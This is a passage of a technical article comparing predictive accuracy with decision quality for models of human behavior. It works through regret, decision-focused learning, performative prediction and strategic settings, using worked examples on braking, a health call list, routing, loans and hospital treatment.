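# Judging Models of Human Behavior by the Decisions They Enable

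## Accuracy, decisions and the difference between them

A model of human behavior is any rule or learned system that predicts what a person or group will do, choose or prefer. Cars, robots, health programs and AI assistants act on these predictions. Engineers usually judge the models by predictive accuracy, which is how closely the predictions match observed behavior, regardless of how people use the predictions. They could also judge a model by decision quality, which is how good the outcome is, under a stated objective, when someone acts on its predictions. The two standards often agree, and a perfect prediction satisfies both. But real models are imperfect, and the more accurate of two models can lead to a worse decision.

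Weather forecasters have long distinguished a forecast's accuracy from its value for decisions. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated whether a forecast matches the forecaster's own judgment, whether it matches the weather that followed, and whether it benefits the people who use it to make decisions. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which is linked to the World Meteorological Organization, gives two examples of how accuracy and usefulness can differ. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season is nearly always right but of little use to anyone. A model that predicts isolated thunderstorms in the right region but at the wrong spots does badly on most standard scores, yet it may help a forecaster write a good public forecast.

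Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argued that how accurately a model must capture a behavior depends on how much the success of the interaction depends on that behavior. A robot that makes tea alongside a person benefits from a good model of how quickly people understand its movements. It gains nothing from a model of how they move their arms, although a robot that hands over dishes from a rack needs one.

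### Three predictions and what follows from them

When a car approaches a junction, its braking, warnings and evasive maneuvers depend on its forecast of where a pedestrian will walk. In *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections*, Avineri, Gil and Aperstein (2026) used neural networks to forecast 2.4 seconds of a pedestrian's path from the previous 1.6 seconds, with paths taken from drone footage of an intersection in Aachen.

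The Indian nonprofit ARMMAN sends automated voice messages with health advice to expectant and new mothers. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers can phone only a fixed number of women each week to keep them listening. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, the system that draws up the weekly call list. For each woman, it predicts the chance that she will be listening next week, given whether she is listening now and whether she gets a call, which makes four probabilities. The effect of a call matters as much as the risk that she will stop listening, because calling a woman who will stop either way doesn't help, even if the system can easily predict that she will stop.

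An AI assistant's developers want to know which of two answers a user would prefer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a reward model, a model of people's preferences between answers, gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted preference. It gives an example from the PRISM dataset, in which a user asked who the South African president was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". The user preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources.

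A prediction affects an outcome only when a planner, the component that turns predictions of other people's behavior into an action, uses it. In the car, the planner is the software that chooses speed and path. In the health program, it is the rule that ranks women for calls, and in the assistant, a procedure that selects or reinforces high-scoring answers plays a similar part. The usual method, called the two-stage approach or predict-then-optimize, first fits the model for accuracy and then chooses the best action as if the model's predictions were true. Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decision-Focused Learning* that this method assumes better predictions will yield better decisions. They survey an alternative, decision-focused learning, which trains the predictive model on the quality of the resulting decisions instead.

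### Scoring a prediction and scoring a decision

Squared error is the square of the gap between the predicted number and the true one, averaged over cases. Log loss, which applies to predicted probabilities, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, also averaged over cases. A model that gives an event a 0.9 chance scores 0.105 if the event occurs and 2.303 if it does not, so log loss penalizes misplaced confidence heavily. *CogJev* (2026), which tests AI models on cognitive experiments, reports that one model, Nox, scored 1.552 against human choices, worse than the 1.386 it would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the four options.

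The standard measure for path forecasts is displacement error, the distance between the forecast path and the path the road user took. Researchers either average it over the forecast period or take it at the end. The best network that Avineri and colleagues trained had an average error of 0.184 meters and a final error of 0.491 meters. They also counted errors above 1 meter, reasoning that a rare large error can delay braking in the situations where braking matters. Displacement error also doesn't account for direction, so an error of half a meter toward the car's lane scores the same as an error of half a meter away from it.

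Regret measures the decision. It is the loss from acting on the model's prediction instead of on the truth. Let *f*(*x*, *c*) be the cost of action *x* when the truth is *c*, let *x\**(*c*) be the best action for that truth, and let *ĉ* be the prediction. In the definition that Mandi and colleagues use,

regret = *f*(*x\**(*ĉ*), *c*) − *f*(*x\**(*c*), *c*).

A wrong prediction has zero regret whenever it leads to an action as good as the one the truth would have led to.

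### A worked example: braking for a pedestrian

Suppose braking causes a loss of 1 unit, from delay and discomfort, a collision causes a loss of 20, and braking always prevents the collision. If the pedestrian steps out with probability *p*, the expected loss is 20*p* from driving on and 1 from braking. The car should therefore brake when *p* exceeds 1/20, or 0.05.

Two situations come up equally often. The true chance of crossing is 0.10 in one and 0.60 in the other. Two models forecast them as follows.

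| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction where the true chance is 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Prediction where the true chance is 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0018 | 0.05 |
| Mean log loss | 0.516 | 0.673 |
| Average cost if braking costs 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Average cost if braking costs 3 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Model A is off by 0.06 in the first situation and exactly right in the second, so its mean squared error is (0.0036 + 0)/2 = 0.0018. Model B is off by 0.10 and 0.30, so its error is (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.05, nearly 28 times as much. Engineers can observe only crossings, not the true chances, but scoring against crossings adds the same 0.165 to both errors, so A's is still lower. A also has the lower log loss.

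With model A, however, the car does not brake in the first situation, because 0.04 is below the threshold. Its average loss there is 20 × 0.10 = 2. In the second situation it brakes, for a loss of 1, so its average loss over the two situations is 1.5. With model B the car brakes both times, for an average loss of 1.0, the same as for a car that knew the true chances. A's regret is therefore 0.5. B's is zero even though it overstates the danger everywhere, because the overstatement does not lead to a worse decision here.

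If the same car is on a wet road with a truck close behind, so that braking carries a loss of 3, the threshold rises to 3/20 = 0.15. Model A leads the car to drive on in the first situation, for a loss of 2, and to brake in the second, for a loss of 3. Its average loss of 2.5 is the lowest possible. Model B still triggers braking both times, for an average loss of 3.0. Model A now ranks above Model B, although neither the models nor their accuracy has changed. B gives the better decisions for thresholds between 0.04 and 0.10, and A does for thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20 and between 0.60 and 0.90. At all other thresholds, the two lead to the same actions.

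*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) restates a theorem from the 1960s that explains this pattern. Squared error on probabilities is proportional to regret averaged evenly over every threshold from 0 to 1. In the example, with the cost of a collision set to 1, A's average regret is 0.0009 and B's is 0.025, in each case half the mean squared error. A's better score therefore means that it has lower regret on average across all thresholds, but the car faces a single cost ratio and so needs only one threshold.

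Log loss is also an average of regret, but it gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.05 counts about five times as much as one of 0.5. This is why the two models have almost the same log loss in the first situation (0.359 for A, 0.362 for B), although B's squared error there is nearly three times A's. The percentage of correct yes-or-no calls is equivalent to regret at a threshold of 0.5, where a missed pedestrian and a needless stop are treated as equally bad. Both models score 75%. Flores and colleagues found that this percentage was the most common metric for such classifiers at two of the three machine learning conferences they surveyed.

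### Somebody chooses the objective

Measuring decision quality always requires a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Here, the weights of 1 and 20 reflect how many needless stops are worth one avoided collision. Traffic data can't settle that, so a manufacturer, a regulator or a court has to, and the passenger and the pedestrian might well choose different weights.

Forecasters know this as the cost/loss problem. A fruit grower can pay to spray trees with water before a frost or risk losing part of the crop. Doswell and Brooks (1998), in *Budget Cutting and the Value of Weather Services*, point out that the ratio of this cost to the potential loss generally differs from one user to the next, so no measure of accuracy suits them all. A weather service that judges itself by the share of frosts it detects can improve its score by predicting frost more often, but this leaves growers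 for whom false alarms are expensive worse off. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research accepts that deliberate overforecasting may be right when a miss has very serious consequences, as with fog at an airport, though squared-error scores harshly penalize forecasters that do this, such as Model B.

The health program's objective is also a choice. ARMMAN counts a woman as engaging in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and SAHELI's planner gets one point for each such week. Listening is a proxy for the program's goal of healthier mothers and infants. If the planner got points for iron tablets taken instead, the best call list might be different.

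Driving benchmarks contain similar choices, which are sometimes hard to see. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares scores from NAVSIM, which tests driving systems on recorded data, with scores from Bench2Drive, an interactive simulator. Systems that give up progress for safety rank high on NAVSIM and lower on Bench2Drive, which penalizes slow driving and running out of time. A benchmark's designers decide whether slow driving counts as bad driving when they set the penalties.

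An accuracy score doesn't require people to agree on how bad each kind of error is, which can be useful when a model will serve many users or when nobody yet knows what it will be for. But the theorem shows that the score still weights the errors, and few people would choose its even mixture of all thresholds if asked. Flores and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to average the regret over only the range of thresholds that experts find plausible. This makes the judgment about errors visible, but someone still has to choose the range, and the choice can change which model looks better. For the braking car, model B has the lower average regret over thresholds from 0.02 to 0.15, while model A has the lower average from 0.02 to 0.20.

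### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers in this field often use two kinds of test. An open-loop test scores predictions against recordings that the system's actions cannot change. A closed-loop test lets the system repeatedly act on its predictions and scores what happens. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, explain why the results can differ. A recording contains only the situations the original driver encountered, whereas a car that strays from that driver's path creates new ones. An open-loop score can also penalize a path that differs from the recorded one but is equally safe.

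Researchers can use recorded traffic to test how well a model forecasts what real people do and, by adding a planner, to see which action the planner would have chosen. They cannot use it to see how a pedestrian would have responded to that action. Closed-loop simulation can generate a response, but it does so with another model of human behavior, so the realism of that response needs separate evidence.

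Simulation makes it possible to vary one kind of error while holding another fixed, which would be hard to do with recorded traffic. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports on 48 simulated models in a grid world. With the decision-relevant error held fixed, total prediction error varied by a factor of 14 or more, and the planner's success rate stayed the same. A simulation cannot show how often real forecasting errors are harmless.

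*Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) explains that training on decisions can outperform training on accuracy when the model is misspecified, meaning that its form cannot match the true behavior however much data it gets. It also explains that a model trained on accuracy can learn more efficiently when its form is right. Proofs can establish such conditions, but whether a given model of pedestrians is misspecified, and how badly, is an empirical question. Benchmarks compare training methods on the same data and objective, but they don't show whether anyone outside the benchmark has that objective.

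Laboratory experiments record real people choosing under known payoffs, so researchers can calculate regret exactly, but the tasks are artificial and the stakes are small. Experiments with language models are easy to repeat, and they let researchers compare a reward model's accuracy score with the answers it selects, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) does. However, findings about the selected answers don't establish whether users were better off.

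Field trials come closest to testing whether a model leads to better decisions. Researchers assign people at random to decisions made with different models, as Verma and colleagues did with ARMMAN's callers, and compare what happens to them. Trials are slow and expensive, and each one tests a single combination of model, planner and population as a whole. They also measure only the outcomes that someone chose to record. For a voice-message program, that means whether mothers listen, unless the researchers also ask them about their health.

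## What the mathematics says about accuracy and decision quality

The braking example used invented models and probabilities. Theorems show how far its result generalizes, how much an inaccurate prediction can worsen a decision, and when training for accuracy is still worthwhile. The theorems below assume that the planner's decisions don't change how people behave.

### The linear decision problem

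In much of the theory, a planner picks an action *x* from a fixed set *S* of feasible actions. Each action is a list of numbers, such as a 1 for every road a route uses and a 0 for every other road. The truth *c* is a list of the same length, such as the travel time on each road. The planner wants to minimize *c* · *x*, the sum of the products of matching entries, which in this example is the route's total travel time. In a one-week version of ARMMAN's call list, *x* marks the women who get a call, *S* contains every list short enough for the staff to handle, and *c* holds the benefit of calling each woman, with a minus sign because the planner minimizes.

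Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, defined the decision loss for such problems as

loss = *c* · *x\**(*ĉ*) − *c* · *x\**(*c*),

which is regret applied to a linear cost, in the same notation as before. If several actions tie for best under the prediction, the loss counts the worst of them. Otherwise a model could predict a cost of zero for everything, which would make every action look optimal, and get a perfect score.

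Doubling every predicted cost leaves the decision loss unchanged, because the same action still has the lowest predicted cost. A model can therefore have zero decision loss even if every travel time it predicts is twice the true value.

### A ceiling on regret

Prediction error limits how large regret can be. Let *d* = *x\**(*ĉ*) − *x\**(*c*), the difference between the action the planner takes and the best one. Regret is then *c* · *d*, which splits into two parts:

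*c* · *d* = (*c* − *ĉ*) · *d* + *ĉ* · *d*.

The last term is zero or negative, because *x\**(*ĉ*) is the cheapest action under the predicted costs. Regret is therefore at most (*c* − *ĉ*) · *d*. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two lists is never more than the product of their lengths, so

regret ≤ ‖*ĉ* − *c*‖ × ‖*d*‖ ≤ ‖*ĉ* − *c*‖ × diameter of *S*.

The bars denote straight-line length, and the diameter is the greatest distance between any two feasible actions. Liu's proof confirms that a perfect prediction has zero regret.

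But of two imperfect models, the one with the lower ceiling can cause more regret. Suppose two routes take 10 and 11 minutes. One model predicts 10.6 and 10.4, an error of 0.85, and sends the driver down the slower route, for a regret of 1 minute. Another predicts 5 and 20, an error of 10.3, about 12 times as large, but it picks the faster route and causes no regret. The routes, written as (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, and multiplying each error by √2 gives ceilings of 1.2 minutes for the first model and 14.6 for the second. An error below 1/√2, or about 0.71, keeps the ceiling under 1 minute, so it cannot lead to the slower route, which takes 1 minute longer.

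The possible cost lists fall into regions, one for each action that can be best. A prediction in the same region as the truth has zero regret, however far it is from the truth, but regret can jump when the prediction crosses a boundary between regions. In the example, the boundary is where the two predicted times are equal.

Still, accuracy and regret are related. Liu shows that moving a prediction further from the truth in the same direction never reduces regret, so the two measures can rank models differently only when the models err in different directions. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) finds that the training adjustment that reduces regret is the one that reduces squared error, after removing the parts of the error that don't affect the decision. Those parts can be large. In portfolio experiments with simulated and real data, *Autocorrelated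 Optimize-via-Estimate* (2026) reports that the model with the best decisions sometimes had double the prediction error of the most accurate one.

### Why a better fit can put the switch in the wrong place

A model that is too simple for the behavior it predicts has to be wrong somewhere, and training it for accuracy can put the errors where they do the most harm. In an example from Liu, a driver chooses between two routes. The first always costs 1, while the cost of the second depends on conditions such as the weather, summarized by a single number from 0 to 8. The driver should switch routes when that number is near 1, because that is where the second route's expected cost crosses 1.

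Least squares, which minimizes squared error, fits a line that matches the past costs well overall but crosses 1 when the number is near 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong route whenever the number is between about 1 and 4. Another line fits much worse but leads to nearly optimal choices because it crosses 1 when the number is near 1. Observations above 4 improve the fit, although the best route there is already clear. Observations near 1 can prevent a wrong choice of route, but least squares gives them no extra weight.

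Elmachtoub and Grigas had used a similar example with 20 observations and a separate line for each route's cost. The lines they trained on decision loss led to the right route every time but were far from the actual costs. Any pair of lines that crossed between 0.8 and 0.9 on their scale would have done equally well. A driver couldn't use such lines to estimate how long the trip will take, and they could lead to the wrong choice if a toll were added to one route. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest that training on a mixture of decision loss and squared error would avoid such lines.

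### When the correct average is not enough

In a linear problem, the planner needs only the average of each uncertain cost, because the average cost of an action is the average of *c* multiplied by *x*. Many other decisions also depend on how widely behavior varies. The standard example is the newsvendor, who must buy papers before knowing how many customers will come. Suppose each paper costs 1, each customer who finds none left costs the vendor 5, and unsold papers are worthless. If the vendor buys *q* papers and *D* customers come, the total cost is

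*q* + 5 × max(*D* − *q*, 0).

If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the single-number forecast with the lowest mean squared error is the average, 50. A vendor who buys 50 papers pays 50 for them and loses an average of 62.5 in missed sales, for a total of 112.5. A vendor who buys 80 pays 80 and loses an average of 10, for a total of 90. No other order has a lower average total, even though 80 as a forecast of demand has a mean squared error of 1,733, compared with 833 for 50.

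The best order is 80 because another paper is worth buying only while the chance of selling it exceeds 1/5, the ratio of its cost to the loss from a missed sale. This is the same kind of threshold as in the braking example. At 80 papers, the chance that demand is higher is exactly 1/5. If demand were always 50, the average would be the same but the best order would be 50, so no rule that uses only the average can be right in both cases.

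The vendor can still put accuracy first by forecasting something else. An accurate forecast of the 80th percentile of demand would give the right order directly, and an accurate forecast of the whole distribution would give the right order whatever the prices. If an unsold paper and a missed sale cost the same, the right target would be the median.

### When training for accuracy gives lower regret

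Decision-focused learning does not always produce better decisions, even though it trains the model on the outcome that matters. In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) compared it with a two-stage approach that fits the model by maximum likelihood. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable, and so minimizes log loss. The decision-focused approach chooses the parameters whose decisions would have performed best on the same data. They proved that, with a well-specified model and enough data, the two-stage approach is no more likely than the decision-focused one to exceed any given level of regret.

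Both methods approach the true parameters as data accumulate, so what separates them is the random error in their estimates. Near the best decision, regret is approximately proportional to the square of that error. For a single parameter *θ* and its estimate *θ̂*,

regret ≈ ½ *H* (*θ̂* − *θ*)²,

where *H* measures how steeply the cost rises away from the best decision. By a classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, maximum likelihood has the smallest possible variance in large samples. Its regret is therefore the smallest too, even though it takes no account of the decision. The proof assumes independent observations, smooth costs and a unique best decision.

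If the model is misspecified, regret may stay above zero under either method, however much data there is. As data grows, the two-stage approach converges to the parameters with the best expected log loss, while decision-focused learning converges to those with the lowest expected regret. Decision-focused learning therefore cannot do worse in the long run than the two-stage approach using the same model.

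Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, found that training a model for accuracy can have an even larger advantage in linear problems. In their simplest example, the planner sees a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The best action is 1 when the number is negative and −1 when it is positive. The model has the right form and has to learn only where to switch. When it is fitted by least squares to *n* observations, its average regret is σ²/(2*n*), where σ² is the variance of the noise. When they trained the model on decisions instead, its regret in simulations shrank roughly as 1/*n*^(2/3). To cut regret to a tenth, the accuracy-trained model needs 10 times as much data and the decision-trained model about 32 times.

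Decision-focused learning is slower here because it uses less of the information in the data. Moving the switching point within the gap between two neighboring observations changes none of the recorded decisions, so decision cost is the same throughout the gap. Squared error changes whenever the line moves, so it can distinguish between these positions. The general theorem requires a well-specified model and a limit on how often the two best actions are nearly tied. Without that limit, the guaranteed bounds for both methods shrink at about the same rate, 1/√*n*.

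Hu and colleagues also tested what happens when the model is wrong. They simulated trips across a grid of 40 road segments, using a complicated formula to set each segment's cost from five features. With the correct formula, the two-stage approach did better than decision-focused training. With a linear model that was too simple, decision-focused training did better, though its decisions could still be poor. With a flexible model, the two-stage approach did better again, and its regret was only slightly higher than with the correct formula.

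This suggests that making a model more flexible can be better than changing its training objective. But in the shortest-path experiments of Elmachtoub and Grigas, a linear model trained on a stand-in for decision loss produced better routes than a random forest, a much more flexible method, even when the true costs were highly nonlinear.

### One model for many decisions

The other major argument for accuracy is that an accurate model can be reused. With the true probability of an event, a planner can calculate the best action for any loss function without further data, as *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) explains. An accurate model of pedestrians could then serve a cautious car, a car that gives more weight to saving time, and a traffic engineer.

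Proper scoring rules, which include squared error and log loss, reward this kind of accuracy. Under a proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) cites a theorem that forecasts leave users with no regret, whatever their objectives, exactly when the forecasts have no regret under every proper scoring rule. Regret in this literature is relative to the best single action in hindsight, which is a weaker standard than the best action for each case.

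The theorem requires good performance on every proper rule, and a low score on one of them doesn't establish that. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) offers a practical check based on plotting each model's average loss at every decision threshold. If one model's curve is never above the other's, every user with a yes-or-no decision can safely prefer that model. The curves of the two braking models cross, so neither model is the better choice for all of these users.

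Several methods try to provide guarantees for many users without requiring perfect predictions. They rely on calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, the events it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. *U-Calibration* (2023) gives a forecasting method for users whose objectives are unknown. Each user's average regret per forecast shrinks toward zero as forecasts accumulate. With more than two possible outcomes, calibrating each outcome's probability separately can still leave users with large regret.

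Calibrating the whole distribution is harder and can require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the number of outcomes. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) proposes a weaker standard, decision calibration, which requires that planners with a limited number of actions be unable to tell the predictions from the truth by the results of their decisions. This takes far less data, and it improved decisions in a test on images of skin lesions. However, *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for choices between two actions.

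*Omnipredictors* (2021) proposes learning one predictor and converting its output into an action with a different formula for each objective. For every objective in a family, the resulting actions must be almost as good as those of the best rule in a chosen comparison class. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) restates a theorem that, for convex objectives, such predictors exist for any data distribution and can be learned from a limited sample. This is a stronger argument for reusing a predictor than the one from true probabilities, because it doesn't need a well-specified model. But if every rule in the comparison class is poor, the predictor's decisions may also be poor. The methods also impose calibration conditions that ordinary training for accuracy may not satisfy.

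Researchers who study human behavior often have no particular decision in mind. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) set out five requirements for scoring such researchers' models. One is that a prediction must get a better expected score if it is closer to the truth on some outcomes and no further away on any. They recommend the squared distance between predicted and observed frequencies. They consider proper scoring rules suitable for training but misleading in reports. For example, squared error is a proper scoring rule on which lower is better. A model that predicts that 60% of players will defect in a game scores 0.48 when 6 out of 10 defect and 0.36 when 9 out of 10 do. The squared distance between frequencies is 0 in the first case and 0.18 in the second.

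These requirements are sensible for describing behavior, but they don't guarantee better decisions. Suppose a robot can clear one of two doorways for a person who has a 0.40 probability of leaving by the left, 0.35 of leaving by the right, and 0.25 of staying. One model predicts 0.30, 0.25 and 0.45 for these outcomes, and another predicts 0.30, 0.35 and 0.35. The second model is closer to the truth on two outcomes and equally close on the other, so any score that meets the requirements must favor it. Yet the robot would clear the right doorway if it used the second model, and the left doorway, which the person is more likely to use, if it used the first.

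### Conditions that favor each approach

Every simple model of human behavior is probably misspecified to some degree. d'Eon and colleagues expect this of any model with few enough parameters for people to interpret. The 2023 theorems imply that the two-stage approach's advantage reverses abruptly as soon as a model is even slightly wrong, a result that is hard to apply in practice. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) showed that with limited data the change is gradual, and that the two-stage approach can keep its advantage when the model is nearly right.

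*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compares misspecification with sampling noise, the random error from limited data. It includes a method that uses no behavioral model and takes the action that would have performed best on past data.

| Misspecification relative to sampling noise | Lowest regret | Middle | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much smaller | Two-stage | Decision-focused | No model |
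| About equal | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem | Depends on the problem |
| Much larger | No model | Decision-focused | Two-stage |

More data reduces the noise but does not correct the form of the model, so a model can fall in the ranking as its data set grows. Suppose that, with *n* observations, the two-stage approach has a regret of 0.01 + 1/*n*, where the constant 0.01 comes from misspecification, and decision-focused learning has a regret of 2/*n*. With 50 observations, the two-stage approach has the lower regret, at 0.03 against 0.04. The two are equal at 100. With 1,000 observations, decision-focused learning has the lower regret, at 0.002 against 0.011. The kind of misspecification also matters, since Lan and colleagues identify forms that have almost no effect on the decision.

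The more decisions a model serves, the stronger the case for accuracy. A model trained only for the braking car's threshold on a dry road may do badly on a wet road. Decision-focused learning would need separate models or an objective that covers both conditions. Hu and colleagues add that people who use a model for advice benefit from seeing a prediction they can judge for themselves and from being able to ask what would happen under different constraints.

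The shape of the costs determines what the model has to predict accurately. For linear costs it only has to predict averages, while for the newsvendor problem it has to predict a percentile of demand. Liu describes a result of Er and Liu that with several products, there may be no single set of predicted demands that leads to the best order, so the planner may need the whole distribution. If a model with a few parameters can describe that distribution, the 2023 theorem still supports fitting it for accuracy. If not, Hu and colleagues suggest that training directly on decisions may be more practical, because a full distribution can be much harder to learn than a rule for choosing an action.

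## What changes when people react to the decision

The regret formula compares two actions against a single truth *c*, which is the same whichever action the planner takes. That is reasonable for the weather, but people often respond to what a planner does, and then the truth is *c*(*x*), which depends on the action *x*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes how a forecast of the fastest route can become wrong because many drivers follow it and congest the road.

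### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if acting on it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In one of their examples, a bank charges an applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default, and the higher rate makes default more likely.

Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters, *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and ℓ(*z*; *θ*) for its loss on a data point *z*. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it produces:

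PR(*θ*) = average of ℓ(*z*; *θ*) over *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, with each model judged on the data that it produces itself. A model is stable if, on the data that it produces, no other model has a lower average loss. If a developer keeps retraining a model on fresh data until it stops changing, the final model is stable. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining does converge when the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model.

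They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same math can describe loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants look risky and half look safe. If everyone paid the same interest rate, 70% of the risky applicants and 30% of the safe ones would default. The model predicts a default probability of 0.5 + *θ* for risky applicants and 0.5 − *θ* for safe ones. The bank sets interest rates based on these predictions, and those rates change the true default probabilities to 0.7 + 0.2*θ* and 0.3 − 0.2*θ*.

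A model fitted to the old data has *θ* = 0.2. Once the bank uses it, 74% of risky applicants default, so repeated retraining raises *θ* to 0.24, then to 0.248, and eventually to 0.25. This is the stable model, which correctly predicts that 75% of risky applicants will default. Its mean squared error is 0.1875. The optimal model has *θ* = 1/3 and predicts that 83.3% of risky applicants will default, but only 76.7% do. Its mean squared error is still lower, at 0.1833, because its exaggerated predictions push borrowers toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

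"Optimal" here means only that the model has the lowest squared error, and risky borrowers are worse off under it than under the stable model. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) describes a tension between forecasting outcomes accurately and steering people toward good outcomes. The loan example shows that a model can even improve its accuracy score by steering people toward bad outcomes.

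The loss can also measure how bad a decision's results are. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that a stable model can then be the worst one available. Its example could describe a bus operator that chooses a service level *x* between 0 and 1. Suppose that ridership is *c* = 0.75*x*, the benefit of the service is *c* × *x*, and its cost is *x*²/2. If the operator treats last month's ridership as fixed, the best service level equals that ridership. Starting from full service, the operator observes a ridership of 0.75 and cuts service to 0.75. Ridership falls to 0.56, the operator cuts service again, and both shrink toward zero.

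The operator's forecasts get more accurate every month. At zero service the forecast of no riders is exactly right, and running no buses is the best response to no riders. But the true net benefit of service level *x* is 0.75*x*² − 0.5*x*² = 0.25*x*², so zero is the worst level and full service is the best. Perdomo and colleagues proved a limit on how far apart stable and optimal models can be. Here that limit is 1.5, larger than the whole range of service levels.

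### Forecasts that come true because someone acted on them

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and it reserves the treatment for patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiation, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit from it.

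Suppose the two groups are the same size, and radiotherapy raises survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumors but makes no difference for slow-growing ones. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy in medicine, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counted as half.

| | Everyone treated | Treatment by predicted survival |
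|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumors | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumors | 40% | 20% |
| Average survival | 50% | 40% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because the hospital has widened the difference between them. A health program that stopped calling the women it expected to drop out could confirm its own predictions in the same way.

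Calibration does show that something has changed, since the model predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumors and only 20% of those patients survive. But calibration would also change if the model had led to better treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not improved any outcomes. Either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. If the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the model will predict 20%, be calibrated again, and lead to the same decisions. It will then be stable, with a squared error of 0.20, compared with 0.24 when everyone got treatment.

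A useful model can also appear to fail. If doctors medicate patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, and the medication works, fewer of those patients have heart attacks, so the model's AUC falls. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would harm its patients. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that preventing the predicted outcome is sometimes the purpose of a medical prediction.

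In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful cases in which the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Their proofs cover a model with a single yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everyone or no one. The results don't show how often hospitals make this mistake, but they show that monitoring accuracy alone cannot rule it out. They argue that the best test is to give a randomly chosen group of clinicians access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

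### Opponents who can see the plan

Sometimes the people who respond want the planner to fail. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (Handina, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a plan and a follower observes it before responding. In the main example, a ranger predicts where elephants are and commits to a probability of patrolling each area. Poachers know these probabilities and where the elephants really are. The ranger plans as if poachers will respond to the predicted locations, but they respond to the true ones. Unlike in performative prediction, the plan does not change the predicted quantity, because the elephants don't react to the patrols.

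A less accurate prediction can lead to a better result, as Handina and colleagues show with a game in which a ranger protects nine areas from poachers. If the poachers attack an area of value *s*, the ranger gains *s* if a patrol is there and loses *s* otherwise. One area is worth 3, six are worth 1, and two are worth nothing. A ranger who predicts that every area is worth 1 patrols them all equally, so the poachers attack the area worth 3, for an expected loss of 2.33. A second ranger predicts 9 for that area and 0 for the rest. This prediction has an error of 6.48, measured as straight-line distance from the true values, compared with 2.45 for the first ranger's. But the second ranger spends more than half of the patrols on the most valuable area, so the poachers attack an area worth 1 instead, and the expected loss is at most 1. A ranger who knew the true values could limit the expected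 loss to 0.79.

This mismatch between accuracy and payoff can also occur when a planner acts alone, as the example of the two driving routes showed, although Handina and colleagues argue otherwise. An opponent adds sensitivity to small errors, since a slight change in the plan can send the poachers to a different area. For one class of games with *N* actions on each side, Handina and colleagues proved that when *N* is large, at least about half of all possible plans are within 1/(2*N*) of a point where the opponent's best response changes.

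They also proved that a wrong prediction can lead to a better outcome than a correct one, which is impossible when nobody responds. In their example, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1. The leader wants the follower's number to be high and close to the leader's own. The follower's best response is half the leader's number plus 1/4.

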